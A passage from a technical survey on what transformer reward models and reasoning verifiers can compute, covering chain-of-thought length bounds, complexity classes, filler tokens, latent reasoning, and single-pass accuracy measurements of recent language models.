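The second inclusion follows from counting operations. The input and the chain together occupy n + t positions, and each position attends to at most n + t others. A Turing machine can therefore redo the whole computation with about (n + t)² additions and multiplications of short numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that about t + log n cells of memory are enough to simulate a chain of t tokens, because between passes the machine needs to keep only the text written so far and can recompute the rest.

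A chain of about log n tokens adds almost nothing to what a verifier can compute, because a shallow circuit can try every possible chain at once. A two-word vocabulary allows about a million chains of 20 tokens. For each chain, the circuit checks whether every token is the one the model would have written after the tokens before it. The checks can all run in parallel, since the candidate chain already supplies the tokens. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's verdict. With a vocabulary of V words and c·log₂ n tokens, the number of chains is n^(c·log₂ V), which is polynomial in n.

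Li and colleagues use this argument to show that logarithmic chains stay inside TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal had placed them in the slightly larger class of problems solvable with O(log n) memory, and knew of no concrete problem for which such a chain would help. But we can infer little from this result about short chains at a fixed input length, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁵ possible chains of just three tokens, too many for any real circuit to try.

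A transformer can simulate any machine with a fixed, finite memory using a chain of linear length. It writes the machine's state after each of the n input symbols and then the verdict, for n + 1 tokens in all. Such a machine can solve the five-object problem, so if TC0 ≠ NC1, linear chains can check bare answers that a single pass cannot. At constant precision, the gain does not depend on a conjecture, because a single pass is limited to AC0, which does not contain parity. A linear chain can compute parity by updating one bit after each input symbol.

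With polynomially long chains of thought, transformers solve exactly the problems in P. Both directions follow from the inclusions above, because the square of a polynomial is also a polynomial. A verifier that reasons at this length can check the value of any nested formula, whether a path exists, the output of a program with a polynomial step limit, and whether a linear-programming solution is optimal without being given a dual solution.

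Li and colleagues reach nearly the same result with a different construction, in which the model evaluates a circuit one gate at a time and writes each gate's output as a token. A circuit with T gates therefore takes T tokens. At each step, attention fetches the two values that the next gate needs, and a feed-forward network combines them. The position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so this construction may use a different model for each input length.

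They also trained small transformers on four problems, including the composition of permutations of five objects. Without a chain, accuracy on that problem was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the partial products as a chain, models with few layers solved it well. A chain also gives the model more labels to learn from, so the researchers ran a control in which the model had to predict the same partial products at the input positions but could not read them back. On the problems that are hard to parallelise, the chain always did better than this control, which suggests that the gain comes from the serial steps. When testing with a chain, they gave the model the correct earlier tokens and measured how often it predicted every token correctly, so it did not have to generate the whole chain unaided.

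These inclusions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that gradient descent can find such weights for some NC1-complete problems.

### One Turing-machine step per token

The first inclusion, TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t), requires a transformer to simulate a Turing machine at one token per step. The machine can overwrite its tape, but a transformer can only append text, so Merrill and Sabharwal have each token record a change: the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved.

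Suppose the head starts on cell 0 and the chain so far records three steps:

| Token | Cell under the head | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | X | Right |
| 2 | 1 | Y | Right |
| 3 | 2 | Z | Left |

To write the fourth token, the transformer has to know which symbol is now under the head. Kolaitis and Sengupta break this into three operations:

1. Add up the moves so far. Right, right and left make +1, so the head is on cell 1.
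2. Find the most recent step at which the head was on cell 1, which is step 2.
3. Read the symbol written at that step, Y.

A feed-forward network then looks up what the machine does in its current state when it reads a Y.

Attention computes averages, not sums, which complicates the first two operations. When the head is back at cell 1 after three moves, the average is 1/3, but it was 1 when the head first reached that cell after a single move. To recognise these as the same cell, the model pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of moves. The resulting pairs, (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1), point in the same direction, so layer normalisation rescales them to the same vector. Merrill and Sabharwal call this a layer-norm hash. A further term in the attention score favours later steps, so that the model finds the last symbol written to the cell.

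The construction uses average hard attention, a mask that stops each position from attending even to itself, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. The upper bounds on time and memory hold with or without these features.

### A hierarchy of budgets

The inclusions leave open whether a somewhat longer chain always helps. A problem that takes n² Turing-machine steps might conceivably have a linear chain. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, settled the question for most budgets. For every reasonable budget r(n) ≥ n and every ε > 0,

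CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε)),

so some problems need more than r tokens but no more than r^(1+ε). The theorem assumes no conjecture about circuits. It builds on the Time Hierarchy Theorem of 1965, which implies, for example, that Turing machines can solve more problems in n⁹ steps than in n³.

The older theorem alone shows only that linear chains are weaker than chains of n⁹ tokens, because linear chains fit within n³ Turing-machine steps and chains of n⁹ tokens can imitate n⁹ steps. The proof narrows this gap by artificially lengthening the input. Suppose quadratic chains could do no more than linear ones, and take any problem that a transformer solves with m³ tokens on inputs of length m.

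1. Append about m^1.5 asterisks to the input. Its new length N is about m^1.5, and m³ is about N², so the padded problem has a quadratic chain.
2. By the supposition, the padded problem also has a linear chain, of about m^1.5 tokens.
3. A transformer that receives the original input can write the asterisks itself and then continue with this linear chain. Together they take about 2·m^1.5 tokens, which is less than m² for large m.

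So cubic chains could do no more than quadratic ones, and therefore no more than linear ones. Repeating the argument extends this to fifth powers and then to ninth powers, which contradicts the coarse result. Most of the technical work in the paper is making a transformer ignore the asterisks at the right moments, since attention would otherwise include them in its averages.

For verifiers, the theorem implies that no fixed polynomial budget is enough for every claim in P. A verifier limited to about n² tokens cannot settle some claims that it could settle with n^2.01. The proof gives no natural example of such a claim, and it does not cover budgets shorter than the input, which matter when a verifier writes a brief comment on a long response. Le and colleagues expect a similar hierarchy for these shorter budgets but could not prove it by padding. They also leave open whether multiplying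 the budget by a power of log r, instead of a power of r, would be enough to let a verifier settle more claims.

### How long a chain particular problems need

For specific problems, theorists have proved lower bounds on chain-of-thought length only in simplified models of the transformer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assumes unique hard attention, in which each attention head reads a single position. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that, wherever the text is cut in two, the later part receives only a fixed number of bits summarising the earlier part and a fixed number of individual tokens from it.

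| Problem | Chain length is at least proportional to | Simplified model |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | Hard attention |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-digit numbers | n | Hard attention |
| Median of n numbers | n | Hard attention |
| Is there a path between two given vertices? | Length of the edge list | Both |
| Do n bits contain more 1s than 0s? | n | Limited communication |
| Do two earlier numbers and the last of n add up to 0, modulo a given number? | n | Limited communication |

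The hard-attention bounds come from a general theorem. If a problem has a chain that grows more slowly than the input, then on long inputs one can fix 1% of the symbols so that the answer no longer depends on the rest. This is impossible for parity, because changing any bit changes the answer, so parity has no such chain. Amiri and colleagues derive that every problem a finite-memory machine can solve either is in AC0 and needs no chain, or needs a chain at least proportional to the input. The five-object problem is outside AC0, so a hard-attention verifier provably needs a linear chain to check bare answers to it.

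The second set of bounds uses a similar idea. Tomlinson and colleagues construct two inputs that have different correct answers but that the model cannot distinguish at any step. Certain tokens common to both inputs receive all the attention, and the summary bits, which are fixed in number, cannot distinguish the remaining tokens. The model therefore writes the same chain and gives the same answer for both inputs, so it is wrong on at least one.

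Neither set of bounds applies directly to softmax attention. A single threshold gate can compute whether 1s outnumber 0s, and averaging over all positions gives a transformer much the same information, so in principle it needs no chain for this task. The two simplified models also give different results for parity, which needs a chain of linear length under hard attention and none under limited communication. For the five-object problem, a wide enough softmax model could use a lookup table to cover about log n letters per token, as it can when a trace skips lines, so about n/log n tokens would be enough.

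Trained models nevertheless behave much as the bounds predict. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of reasoning tokens GPT-5.2 used on their three problems grew roughly linearly with the input, and that performance fell substantially when they set the token budget too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro used even more tokens. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on parity for up to 500 bits and shortened the chain by keeping only every k-th intermediate result. Training succeeded up to about k = 3. They leave open whether, for any of their problems, a softmax model could learn a chain that grows more slowly than the input.

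A chain can sometimes be shorter than the input. Tomlinson and colleagues show that when each entry of a list points to another entry, the chain length needed to follow k pointers depends on k, not on the length of the list. Merrill and Sabharwal's result gives a chain of about n² tokens for finding a path in a directed graph. Amiri and colleagues reduce this to the length of the edge list by writing out a breadth-first search, though they allow a different model for each input length.

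The policy and the verifier can also each write some of the steps. If a response to a 1,024-letter permutation problem gives a line after every 32nd letter, the verifier has 32 gaps to fill. The gaps are independent, so 32 copies of the verifier can fill them at the same time. The total amount of text stays about the same, but the longest sequence falls from 1,024 lines to 32.

### Adding computation without visible text

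Developers could also give a scalar reward model more computation without having it write anything. The simplest way is to add filler tokens to the input, but this does not remove the limit. The tokens are known in advance, so the model processes them all in the same pass. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes the result as wider parallel computation, whereas a chain of thought makes the computation deeper.

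The extra width can still help within TC0. For example, to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, a model could assign one filler token to each pair and use that token to check for the third number. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports problems that transformers learn to solve perfectly with filler tokens but cannot solve without them. Under hard attention, however, filler tokens are a poor substitute for a written chain. Amiri and colleagues prove that computing the parity of n bits takes more filler tokens than any polynomial in n, while a chain of partial results needs only about n tokens.

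More layers remove the limit, provided their number grows with the input. A model can compose 1,024 permutations in ten rounds by combining neighbours in pairs. It can search for paths similarly, finding in round k which vertices are within 2ᵏ steps of one another. If each round takes a fixed number of layers, the total depth grows with log n.

Developers can loop a block of layers, applying the same weights as many times as the input requires, instead of training a deeper model for longer inputs. Svete and colleagues show that transformers that loop about (log n)ᵈ times on inputs of length n, with logarithmic precision and polynomially many filler tokens, can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ. These are the problems that threshold circuits of polynomial size and depth about (log n)ᵈ can solve. When d = 1, the number of loops would stay modest at practical lengths, since log₂ of a million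 is only about 20.

Latent thought methods feed the model's internal vectors back into it instead of words. They include looping and Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which uses the last hidden vector in place of the next token. Xu and Sato (2026) find in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that both methods reach TCᵏ with about (log n)ᵏ iterations if the vectors may be polynomially wide. A written chain of the same length stays inside TCᵏ⁻¹.

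A written token carries the result of one small operation, while a latent iteration can update many results at once. The number of tokens in a chain therefore grows with the size of the circuit (its total number of operations), and the number of latent iterations grows with its depth (the longest sequence of operations that depend on one another). For a 1,024-letter permutation problem, the natural chain has about 1,000 lines, but ten latent iterations are enough.

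Each loop of a block recomputes the vectors for the whole text, which takes much more arithmetic than writing one token. Xu and Sato argue that the two still take a similar amount of time, because a model that writes tokens one at a time spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

Looped layers and latent thought would thus lift the limit on a scalar reward model without visible text, as long as the number of iterations grows with the input. The model would still compute the score with a linear map from the last vector, but people could not read its reasoning. If the number of iterations is at most a power of log n, the model can solve only problems in NC, the union of all the classes TCᵈ, and most theorists believe that P is larger. If they are right, such a model could not verify every claim in P, and checking the output of an arbitrary program would require many more iterations.

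Xu and Sato also identify an advantage of written chains. A model writing a chain samples its tokens at random, which lets it estimate some quantities that are too hard to compute exactly, such as the number of solutions to certain kinds of problem. They compare this with latent thought without randomness, so the advantage comes from the sampling rather than the text itself.

### What more reasoning does not fix

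A verifier whose chain of reasoning is polynomially long can decide only problems in P. If it could correctly judge every claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment, P would equal NP. As Tomlinson and colleagues note, the same holds for every NP-hard problem. An exponentially long chain could check that a formula is unsatisfiable by trying every assignment, but for 100 variables this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion assignments per second.

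This limit applies to the worst case. Many unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations, and a reasoning verifier may find one and write it out. But failing to find a satisfying assignment does not show that none exists.

Reasoning also cannot supply missing information. Suppose a response states that a company had 412 employees in March, and neither the prompt nor the verifier's training data contains the figure. The verifier would receive the same input and write the same kind of analysis if the true number were 421, so any score it gives will be wrong in one of the two cases. A longer chain of reasoning or more samples cannot help, but adding a document or search result that contains the figure can.

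The table shows what a verifier with suitable weights could check at every input length, assuming that TC0 ≠ NC1, NC ≠ P and P ≠ NP. Each later row also includes the checks in the first row.

| Verifier | Claims it can check | Claims still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model or process reward model | Satisfying assignments, listed cycles, products, complete traces | Bare answers to the five-object problem |
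| The same with filler tokens | All of TC0 | Bare answers to the five-object problem |
| Reasoning verifier, chain of about log n tokens | Nothing beyond TC0 | Bare answers to the five-object problem |
| Looped or latent reward model, about log n iterations | Bare answers to the five-object problem, nested formulas, existence of paths | Outputs of arbitrary programs with a polynomial step limit |
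| Reasoning verifier, chain of about n tokens | Anything a Turing machine can check in linear time, including the five-object problem | Some claims that take slightly longer chains |
| Reasoning verifier, polynomial chain | Everything in P, including program outputs and optimality without a dual | Bare claims that a formula is satisfiable or unsatisfiable |
| Any of these | | Claims that depend on facts in neither the input nor the weights |

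## From theorems to trained reward models

The limits in that table apply to models that must be right at every input length, and the abilities in it assume the best possible weights. A reward model in use has a maximum input length, a particular mix of questions to judge and whatever weights its training produced, so it may do better than the table suggests on some tasks and worse on others.

### Shortcuts at practical lengths

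A model can compose n permutations in about log n rounds by combining neighbours in pairs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a transformer can do this for any machine with a fixed amount of memory. The number of layers grows with log n, and the width depends only on the machine's number of states. They call this a shortcut because it uses far fewer layers than the machine takes steps.

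One shortcut in a model with a causal mask combines letters in rounds. In the first round, each position t fetches the letter before it, so its vector holds the combined effect of two letters. In the second, it fetches the vector at position t − 2, which covers the two letters before those, bringing the total to four. In the third, it fetches the vector at t − 4. Position 8 then holds the combined effect of all eight letters after fetching only one vector per round.

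Twenty rounds cover 2²⁰ letters, or 1,048,576. If each round takes three layers, the 61-layer DeepSeek model has room for 20 rounds, enough for its entire million-token context. So even if no fixed transformer can solve the five-object problem at every length, a transformer as deep as DeepSeek's could solve it at every length that fits in its context.

Many tasks that look serial have even shallower solutions. For machines whose group structure is solvable, Liu and colleagues use the Krohn–Rhodes theorem to break the machine into counters and resettable memory cells. A single layer can simulate either kind of part, so the number of layers depends on the number of states, not the input length. Two layers can also track a robot that moves left or right along a corridor of any length and stays put when it hits a wall, provided the transformer has an extra operation that takes maximums. The model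 finds the robot's most recent contact with a wall and adds up the moves since then.

Training can find shortcuts too. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 finite-memory machines, with inputs 100 symbols long. The models saw at most a million training sequences, far too few to memorise the task. On new sequences from the same distribution, accuracy was above 99% for every machine, including two built on the permutations of five objects. These figures come from the best of 20 training runs, and training was unstable.

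He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how many letters a single pass can reliably handle as layers are added. Each letter was one of the 60 even permutations of five objects, meaning those produced by an even number of swaps. At every position, the model had to give the combined permutation so far. Models with two layers were reliable for about the first 8 letters, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. The longest inputs in this comparison had 128 letters, which may have limited the eight-layer result. Three depths are also too few to show whether the range grows exponentially with the number of layers, as the shortcut would allow, or more slowly.

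Anyone who claims that a reward model cannot verify bare answers to a problem should therefore specify the input length at which it fails. For a deep model, that length may be greater than that of any input it will ever receive.

### One wrong answer among all possible inputs

A single pass may fail very rarely even at a length where it must fail on some input, because a separation between complexity classes implies only that every shallow circuit gets at least one input wrong.

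The theorem by Ran-Milo and colleagues on finding the end of one of two chains is an example. Let each chain have n vertices. If TC0 ≠ NC1, then for infinitely many n no transformer with a fixed number of layers can exceed a success rate of

1 − 1/( (2n)! · 2(n − 1) )

in a single step on uniformly random questions.

Each question consists of two chains and a starting vertex that is not already the end of its chain, so there are (2n)! · (n − 1) possible questions. By the conjecture, the model's most probable answer is wrong on at least one of them. On that question, the right answer has a probability of at most 1/2, so the average probability of the right answer over all questions is at most 1 − 1/(2 · (2n)! · (n − 1)).

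With n = 3 there are 1,440 questions, and the bound is 1 − 1/2880, or about 99.97%. Picking one of the two end vertices at random would score 50%. With n = 10 the bound allows one error in about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ attempts, so a test running a million questions per second would take more than a million years, on average, to find one. The theorem also doesn't identify which lengths are hard, and 3 and 10 may not be among them.

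The same paper's comparison with a chain of thought also involves error rates far too small to measure. Ran-Milo and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that follows the chain vertex by vertex and show that, for some n, its error rate is below the lower bound for a model that answers in a single step. With n = 15 and eight-bit weights, their formula puts the transformer's error rate below 10⁻⁴⁴. If 15 is one of the hard lengths, the single-step model's error rate is at least about 10⁻³⁴.

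The true single-step success rate may be much lower than the bound, but worst-case hardness alone cannot show that. He and colleagues give an example of a problem that is hard in the worst case, yet a shallow circuit answers almost every question correctly. A share 1 − 2⁻ⁿ of the questions are words of n letters, each an even permutation, in which at most three letters move anything. The remaining questions are arbitrary. For the first kind, a threshold circuit can number the letters that move something by counting, fetch the first, second and third, and look up their combined effect in a table with 60³ = 216,000 rows. The problem is still outside TC0 if the conjecture holds, but the circuit errs on at most a share 2⁻ⁿ of the questions, which is less than 10⁻³⁰ for 100 letters. Many real records resemble this case. In a warehouse log, for example, most entries don't affect the item someone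 asks about.

A reward model can thus score some responses incorrectly, and so fail to verify a property in the strict sense, yet still get every question right on any benchmark people could build. Predicting errors that a benchmark would detect requires a result about typical inputs.

### When typical inputs are as hard as the worst

Such a result exists for the five-object problem, because one can turn any hard word into random words whose answers reveal the answer to the original. *Interleaved group products* (2018) credits this technique, called random self-reduction, to Babai in 1987 and Kilian in 1988.

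Let each letter be any of the 60 even permutations. Inserting a permutation and its inverse between two letters changes nothing. In the word ac, for instance, one can insert a and a⁻¹ in the middle and regroup the result as (aa)(a⁻¹c). The letters are different, but the word still has the same effect. To randomise a whole word g₁g₂…gₙ, draw permutations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ at random and replace each letter gᵢ with

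hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ · gᵢ · hᵢ.

The inner h's cancel, so the new word's result is h₀⁻¹ · y · hₙ, where y is the original word's result. Multiplying by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right recovers y. For a fixed h₀, every possible new word comes from exactly one choice of h₁ to hₙ, so the new word is uniformly random whatever the original was.

Suppose a shallow circuit gives the right result for 60% of uniformly random words. One can then build a circuit that solves every word of length n:

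1. Randomise the word 205n times, independently.
2. Run a copy of the 60% circuit on each new word, all side by side.
3. Undo the ends of each output and take the majority.

Each copy is right with probability 0.6, even if the circuit gets the original word wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the majority vote is wrong with probability at most e^(−4.1n), which is less than 60⁻ⁿ. There are 60ⁿ words of length n, so at least one way of fixing the random permutations makes the vote right for all of them. Building those permutations into the circuit removes the randomness. The randomising step needs only small lookup tables and the vote needs threshold gates, so the depth is still constant. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no such circuit exists, so no single pass can reach 60% on random words at every length.

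The same argument works for 51%, with about a hundred times as many copies. Below one half, a wrong answer might get more votes than the right one, so He and colleagues use the pattern of errors. After the ends are undone, the outputs scatter around the right answer with 60 frequencies that are the same for every word of a given length. The circuit can store these frequencies, compare them with the votes for each candidate answer, and choose the best fit. For the even permutations of five objects, only one candidate fits unless the circuit was guessing. They conclude that a single pass cannot beat the guessing rate of 1/60 by more than 1/nᵏ, for any fixed k, on long random words.

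If odd permutations are also allowed, there are 120 possible results. The best success rate is still about 1/60, twice the guessing rate, because counting swaps rules out half of the results.

#### The same limit for a verifier

A reward model has to judge a proposed result, which could be easier than computing the result. *Shielding circuits with groups* (Miles and Viola, 2014) settles this case by comparing two sources of words. One produces uniformly random words, and the other produces random words with a particular result, say α. If TC0 ≠ NC1, then for every k there are infinitely many lengths n at which no threshold circuit of fixed depth with at most nᵏ gates can distinguish the sources with an advantage greater than n⁻ᵏ.

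Suppose a reward model receives a word and the bare claim that its result is α. The claim is true for words from the second source and false 59 times out of 60 for words from the first. A model that cannot tell the sources apart accepts true and false claims at almost the same rate, so its accuracy is about 50% on a test set with equal numbers of each. Counting swaps brought a scorer to 75% when odd permutations were allowed, but it doesn't help when every permutation is even. The model also does no better than chance at ranking the correct result above a random wrong one for the same word.

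This limit applies to any procedure with a constant number of passes, including a reasoning verifier with a fixed token budget. He and colleagues tested the underlying prediction on small transformers that had learned to write out every running result before answering. The models were always right at lengths up to 128 when they used their own chain of results. Replacing the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template reduced accuracy to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing among 60 answers.

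#### Conditions on the average-case result

The conjecture must hold in a stronger form than usual: some problem in NC1 can't be solved even with a different TC0 circuit for each input length. This is necessary because the permutations built into the amplified circuit may differ from one length to the next. The standard version of this stronger conjecture guarantees only that circuits fail at infinitely many lengths, so the average-case limit is guaranteed only at infinitely many lengths too. To extend the limit to all sufficiently long words, He and colleagues assume that every TC0 circuit family fails at all large lengths.

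The letters must also be uniformly random. The earlier strings of a's and b's don't meet this requirement, because inserting random permutations produces letters other than a and b. One could spell each random permutation as a short string of a's and b's, but the resulting long strings would not be typical of uniformly random strings of a's and b's.

A related result would hold even if TC0 and NC1 were equal. Let L be the class of problems that a deterministic machine with O(log n) memory can solve. It contains NC1, and most theorists expect it to be larger. Miles and Viola conjectured that random words are hard even for NC1 circuits if the number of objects grows with the length of the word. Miles proved this in *Iterated group products and leakage resilience against NC1* (2013), assuming that NC1 ≠ L. The proof again turns arbitrary words into random ones and then fixes the random choices.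 A forward pass is in TC0 and therefore in NC1, so the limit applies to reward models too.

For these word problems, no amount of data and no choice of loss will let a reward model of fixed depth verify bare answers noticeably better than chance on long enough inputs of the right kind. The argument depends on randomising a question so that the original answer can still be recovered, which is possible with permutations because each has an inverse. No one knows how to turn a competition problem or a legal argument into a uniformly random one with a related answer, so theory gives no comparable prediction of the error rate for most of what reward models judge.

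### What training finds

The limits discussed so far hold for whatever weights training produces. Positive results only show that suitable weights exist, and in some known cases gradient descent usually doesn't find them.

#### Parity and other sensitive functions

Parity is in TC0, and one transformer layer can compute it by averaging the bits and mapping the average to "odd" or "even". But flipping any one bit changes the answer. With 1,000 bits, a single flip moves the average by only 0.001, and the feed-forward network must switch its output at each of these steps. The sign of a long product also flips whenever one factor changes sign, so a verifier that checks such a sign faces the same difficulty.

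Liu and colleagues show that a network can learn parity and still fail on strings unlike those it was trained on. Their models appeared to count the 1s and then look up whether the count was odd. In a random string of 100 bits, the count lies between 35 and 65 about 99.8% of the time, so training includes almost no examples outside that range. Accuracy fell when 1s were more or less frequent than in training, and it fell sharply on strings longer than the training ones. Shifting the position numbers at random during training helped but didn't remove the problem.

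Training can also fail to find a complete solution when one exists. He and colleagues combined the even permutations of four objects with a counter that counts to five and starts again. This group also has 60 elements but is solvable, so a shallow circuit can compute every result. Their four-layer models learned only the part that counting can determine, which leaves four candidates for each result. On inputs of 64 and 128 letters, the models almost always identified the right set of four, but they identified the right element only 25% of the time. On the 120 permutations of five objects, some training runs found the swap-counting shortcut and others stayed at the guessing rate of 1/120.

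#### How often training supplies a label

The most encouraging results on shortcuts come from training that gives the model the correct state after every symbol. As Liu and colleagues hid more of these states, transformers often failed to learn the permutations of five objects. An LSTM, a network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, was much less affected.

The experiments by He and colleagues suggest the same thing. Four-layer models trained with a label at every letter learned to track about 30 letters in a single pass. But models of the same depth trained to write only every second running result did no better than guessing, although each step had to combine only two more letters. Labels may not fully explain the difference, since the two tasks also differ in format.

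Outcome classifiers get only one label per response, far less information than any of these models received. Training that finds a shortcut with 100 labels per example may not find it with one. So when an outcome classifier fails a check well inside TC0, its training may be the cause, and the failure is not evidence for the circuit limit.

#### Chains longer than those in training

Reasoning verifiers also have to learn their procedure, and they often have to apply it at lengths they haven't seen in training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) studies this for an idealised learner, which is given correct chains of thought up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that reproduces them. A task counts as learnable if, once the training chains are long enough, the chosen transformer also gets much longer chains right.

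To find out which tasks are learnable in this sense, Kraus and colleagues use C-RASP, the programming language based on counts and comparisons. Earlier work had shown that, under the same idealised learner, a transformer generalises to longer inputs if a C-RASP program can express the task. Kraus and colleagues prove that when such a program writes a chain of thought over a fixed vocabulary, the yes-or-no problems it solves are still in TC0. A verifier that has learned to reason at any length would then be confined to the same class as a scalar reward model, even though weights exist that solve much harder problems.

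This applies to models without position encodings and to models that number their positions, and Kraus and colleagues expect the same for two other common encodings, RoPE and ALiBi. For a problem outside TC0, the theorem implies only that generalisation fails for some relation between training length and test length, and that relation could be one where test length grows much faster than training length. It doesn't rule out training on chains of 1,000 steps and succeeding at 2,000.

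The trouble comes from copying arbitrary strings and from finding the most recent entry of a certain kind. Simulating a Turing machine depends on the second operation, since at each step the model must find the last symbol written to the current cell. Kraus and colleagues avoid both by changing the format of the chain. First, every cell gets its own token, called a signpost, so the vocabulary grows with the size of the problem. Second, the chain records changes of value instead of values. Suppose the entries for one cell are "blank to X", "X to Y" and "Y to X". The cell has changed to X twice and from X once, so it must now contain X. The model can work this out by counting the entries in any order, without finding the latest one. With this format, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, and the chain is only a constant factor longer than the computation.

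The changes also help in practice. Kraus and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on parity, Boolean formulas and permutations. These models did not generalise to longer chains in the usual format, but did better with signposts and recorded changes. Prompts that used these ideas also improved the results of pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A deployed model's vocabulary is fixed, but so is its context length, so enough signposts could cover every input it accepts.

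Results about actual gradient descent are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues, who proved that training can find a chain of thought for composing permutations, also worked out how far their one-layer model generalises. When the task is to follow one object through a series of permutations, the model generalises only to a constant multiple of its training length, because many different permutations send a given object to the same place and these similar steps draw attention away from the relevant one. When only one action leads from any given state to any other, attention stays focused and the model generalises much further.

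Huang and colleagues also show how to extend the length of permutation problems a model can solve. The model solves problems twice as long as those it was trained on, trains on its own solutions, and repeats this until it reaches the maximum length in their setting. Going from 8 steps to 1,024 would take seven doublings. A reasoning verifier may therefore need training at or near the lengths it will be used on. Otherwise it can fail on a long response even though a chain of thought could, in principle, check it.

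## How much serial work current models do in one pass

The experiments on shortcuts used small networks trained for a single task, but most reward models start as large language models, which learn many skills at once. Researchers test how much such a model can work out in one pass by making it answer a question immediately, without writing out intermediate steps.

### Competition problems answered at once

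Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) tested 21 models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, mostly from American middle-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The prompt included ten example questions with bare answers and an instruction to reply with only a number. For Anthropic's models, Greenblatt also began the reply with "Answer:", so the next token had to start the answer.

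| Model | Question once | Question five times | Question, then counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9% | 11.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 19.2% | 21.9% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 31.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |

With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6%.

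Greenblatt assembled this set because the model had probably memorised the usual ones. On older contest problems and the MATH benchmark, Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80–90% correctly, and its success was unrelated to difficulty. On the new set, success fell smoothly as the problems got harder, though some of its answers may still have been in the training data.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it has a 50% success rate. Researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Greenblatt had no human timings, so he asked Opus 4.5 how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When the prompt repeated the question five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems estimated to take three to four minutes.

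This horizon doubled about once a year until mid-2026, according to Rohan Subramani, who tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that September. Astra broke that trend, with a horizon of probably 15 to 40 minutes across 31 kinds of short-answer task, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5 (*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, 2026). The same researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028. Their prompt told Astra to give the final answer as its first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens.

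The overall estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. This made the fitted curve nearly flat and put the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The result for competition maths does not depend on this assumption. Astra solved 77% of 897 problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and its horizon on them was between 17 and 41 minutes.

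A verifier has to be right much more often than half the time. At 80% success, Astra's estimated horizon across all the tasks is only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary benchmarks included.

A 20-minute horizon also doesn't mean 20 minutes' worth of consecutive steps, because people spend much of that time on recall and independent pieces of arithmetic, which a transformer can do in parallel. Subramani found questions that Astra often gets wrong but that people who know the relevant facts could probably answer in under two minutes.

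### Repeating the question or adding filler

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* cites tests in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from filler tokens. Opus 4.5 gains about six points on the competition problems, whether the filler added after the question counts to 300, consists of dots or repeats the question. When Greenblatt promised filler in the prompt but left it out, accuracy was 45.8%, about the same as without the promise, so the extra tokens themselves seem to matter.

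Repeating a question may have another advantage in models with a causal mask. Early words in the first copy cannot attend to later ones, but every word in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy.

The gains were larger on generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. On 600 of these, giving Opus 4.5 ten copies of the question raised its accuracy from 46.8% to 59.8%. But using a count to 100 as filler lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the same expressions from 53.2% to 31.8%, although repeating the question raised it.

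In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, compute at the filler positions. They gave the models five examples before each question. On 800 small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. To see intermediate results, they converted the hidden vectors at each layer into words with the model's own output map. When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

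They also copied the filler vectors from one question into another that had a different fact but the same number to add. The first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the model uses what it computes at the filler positions.

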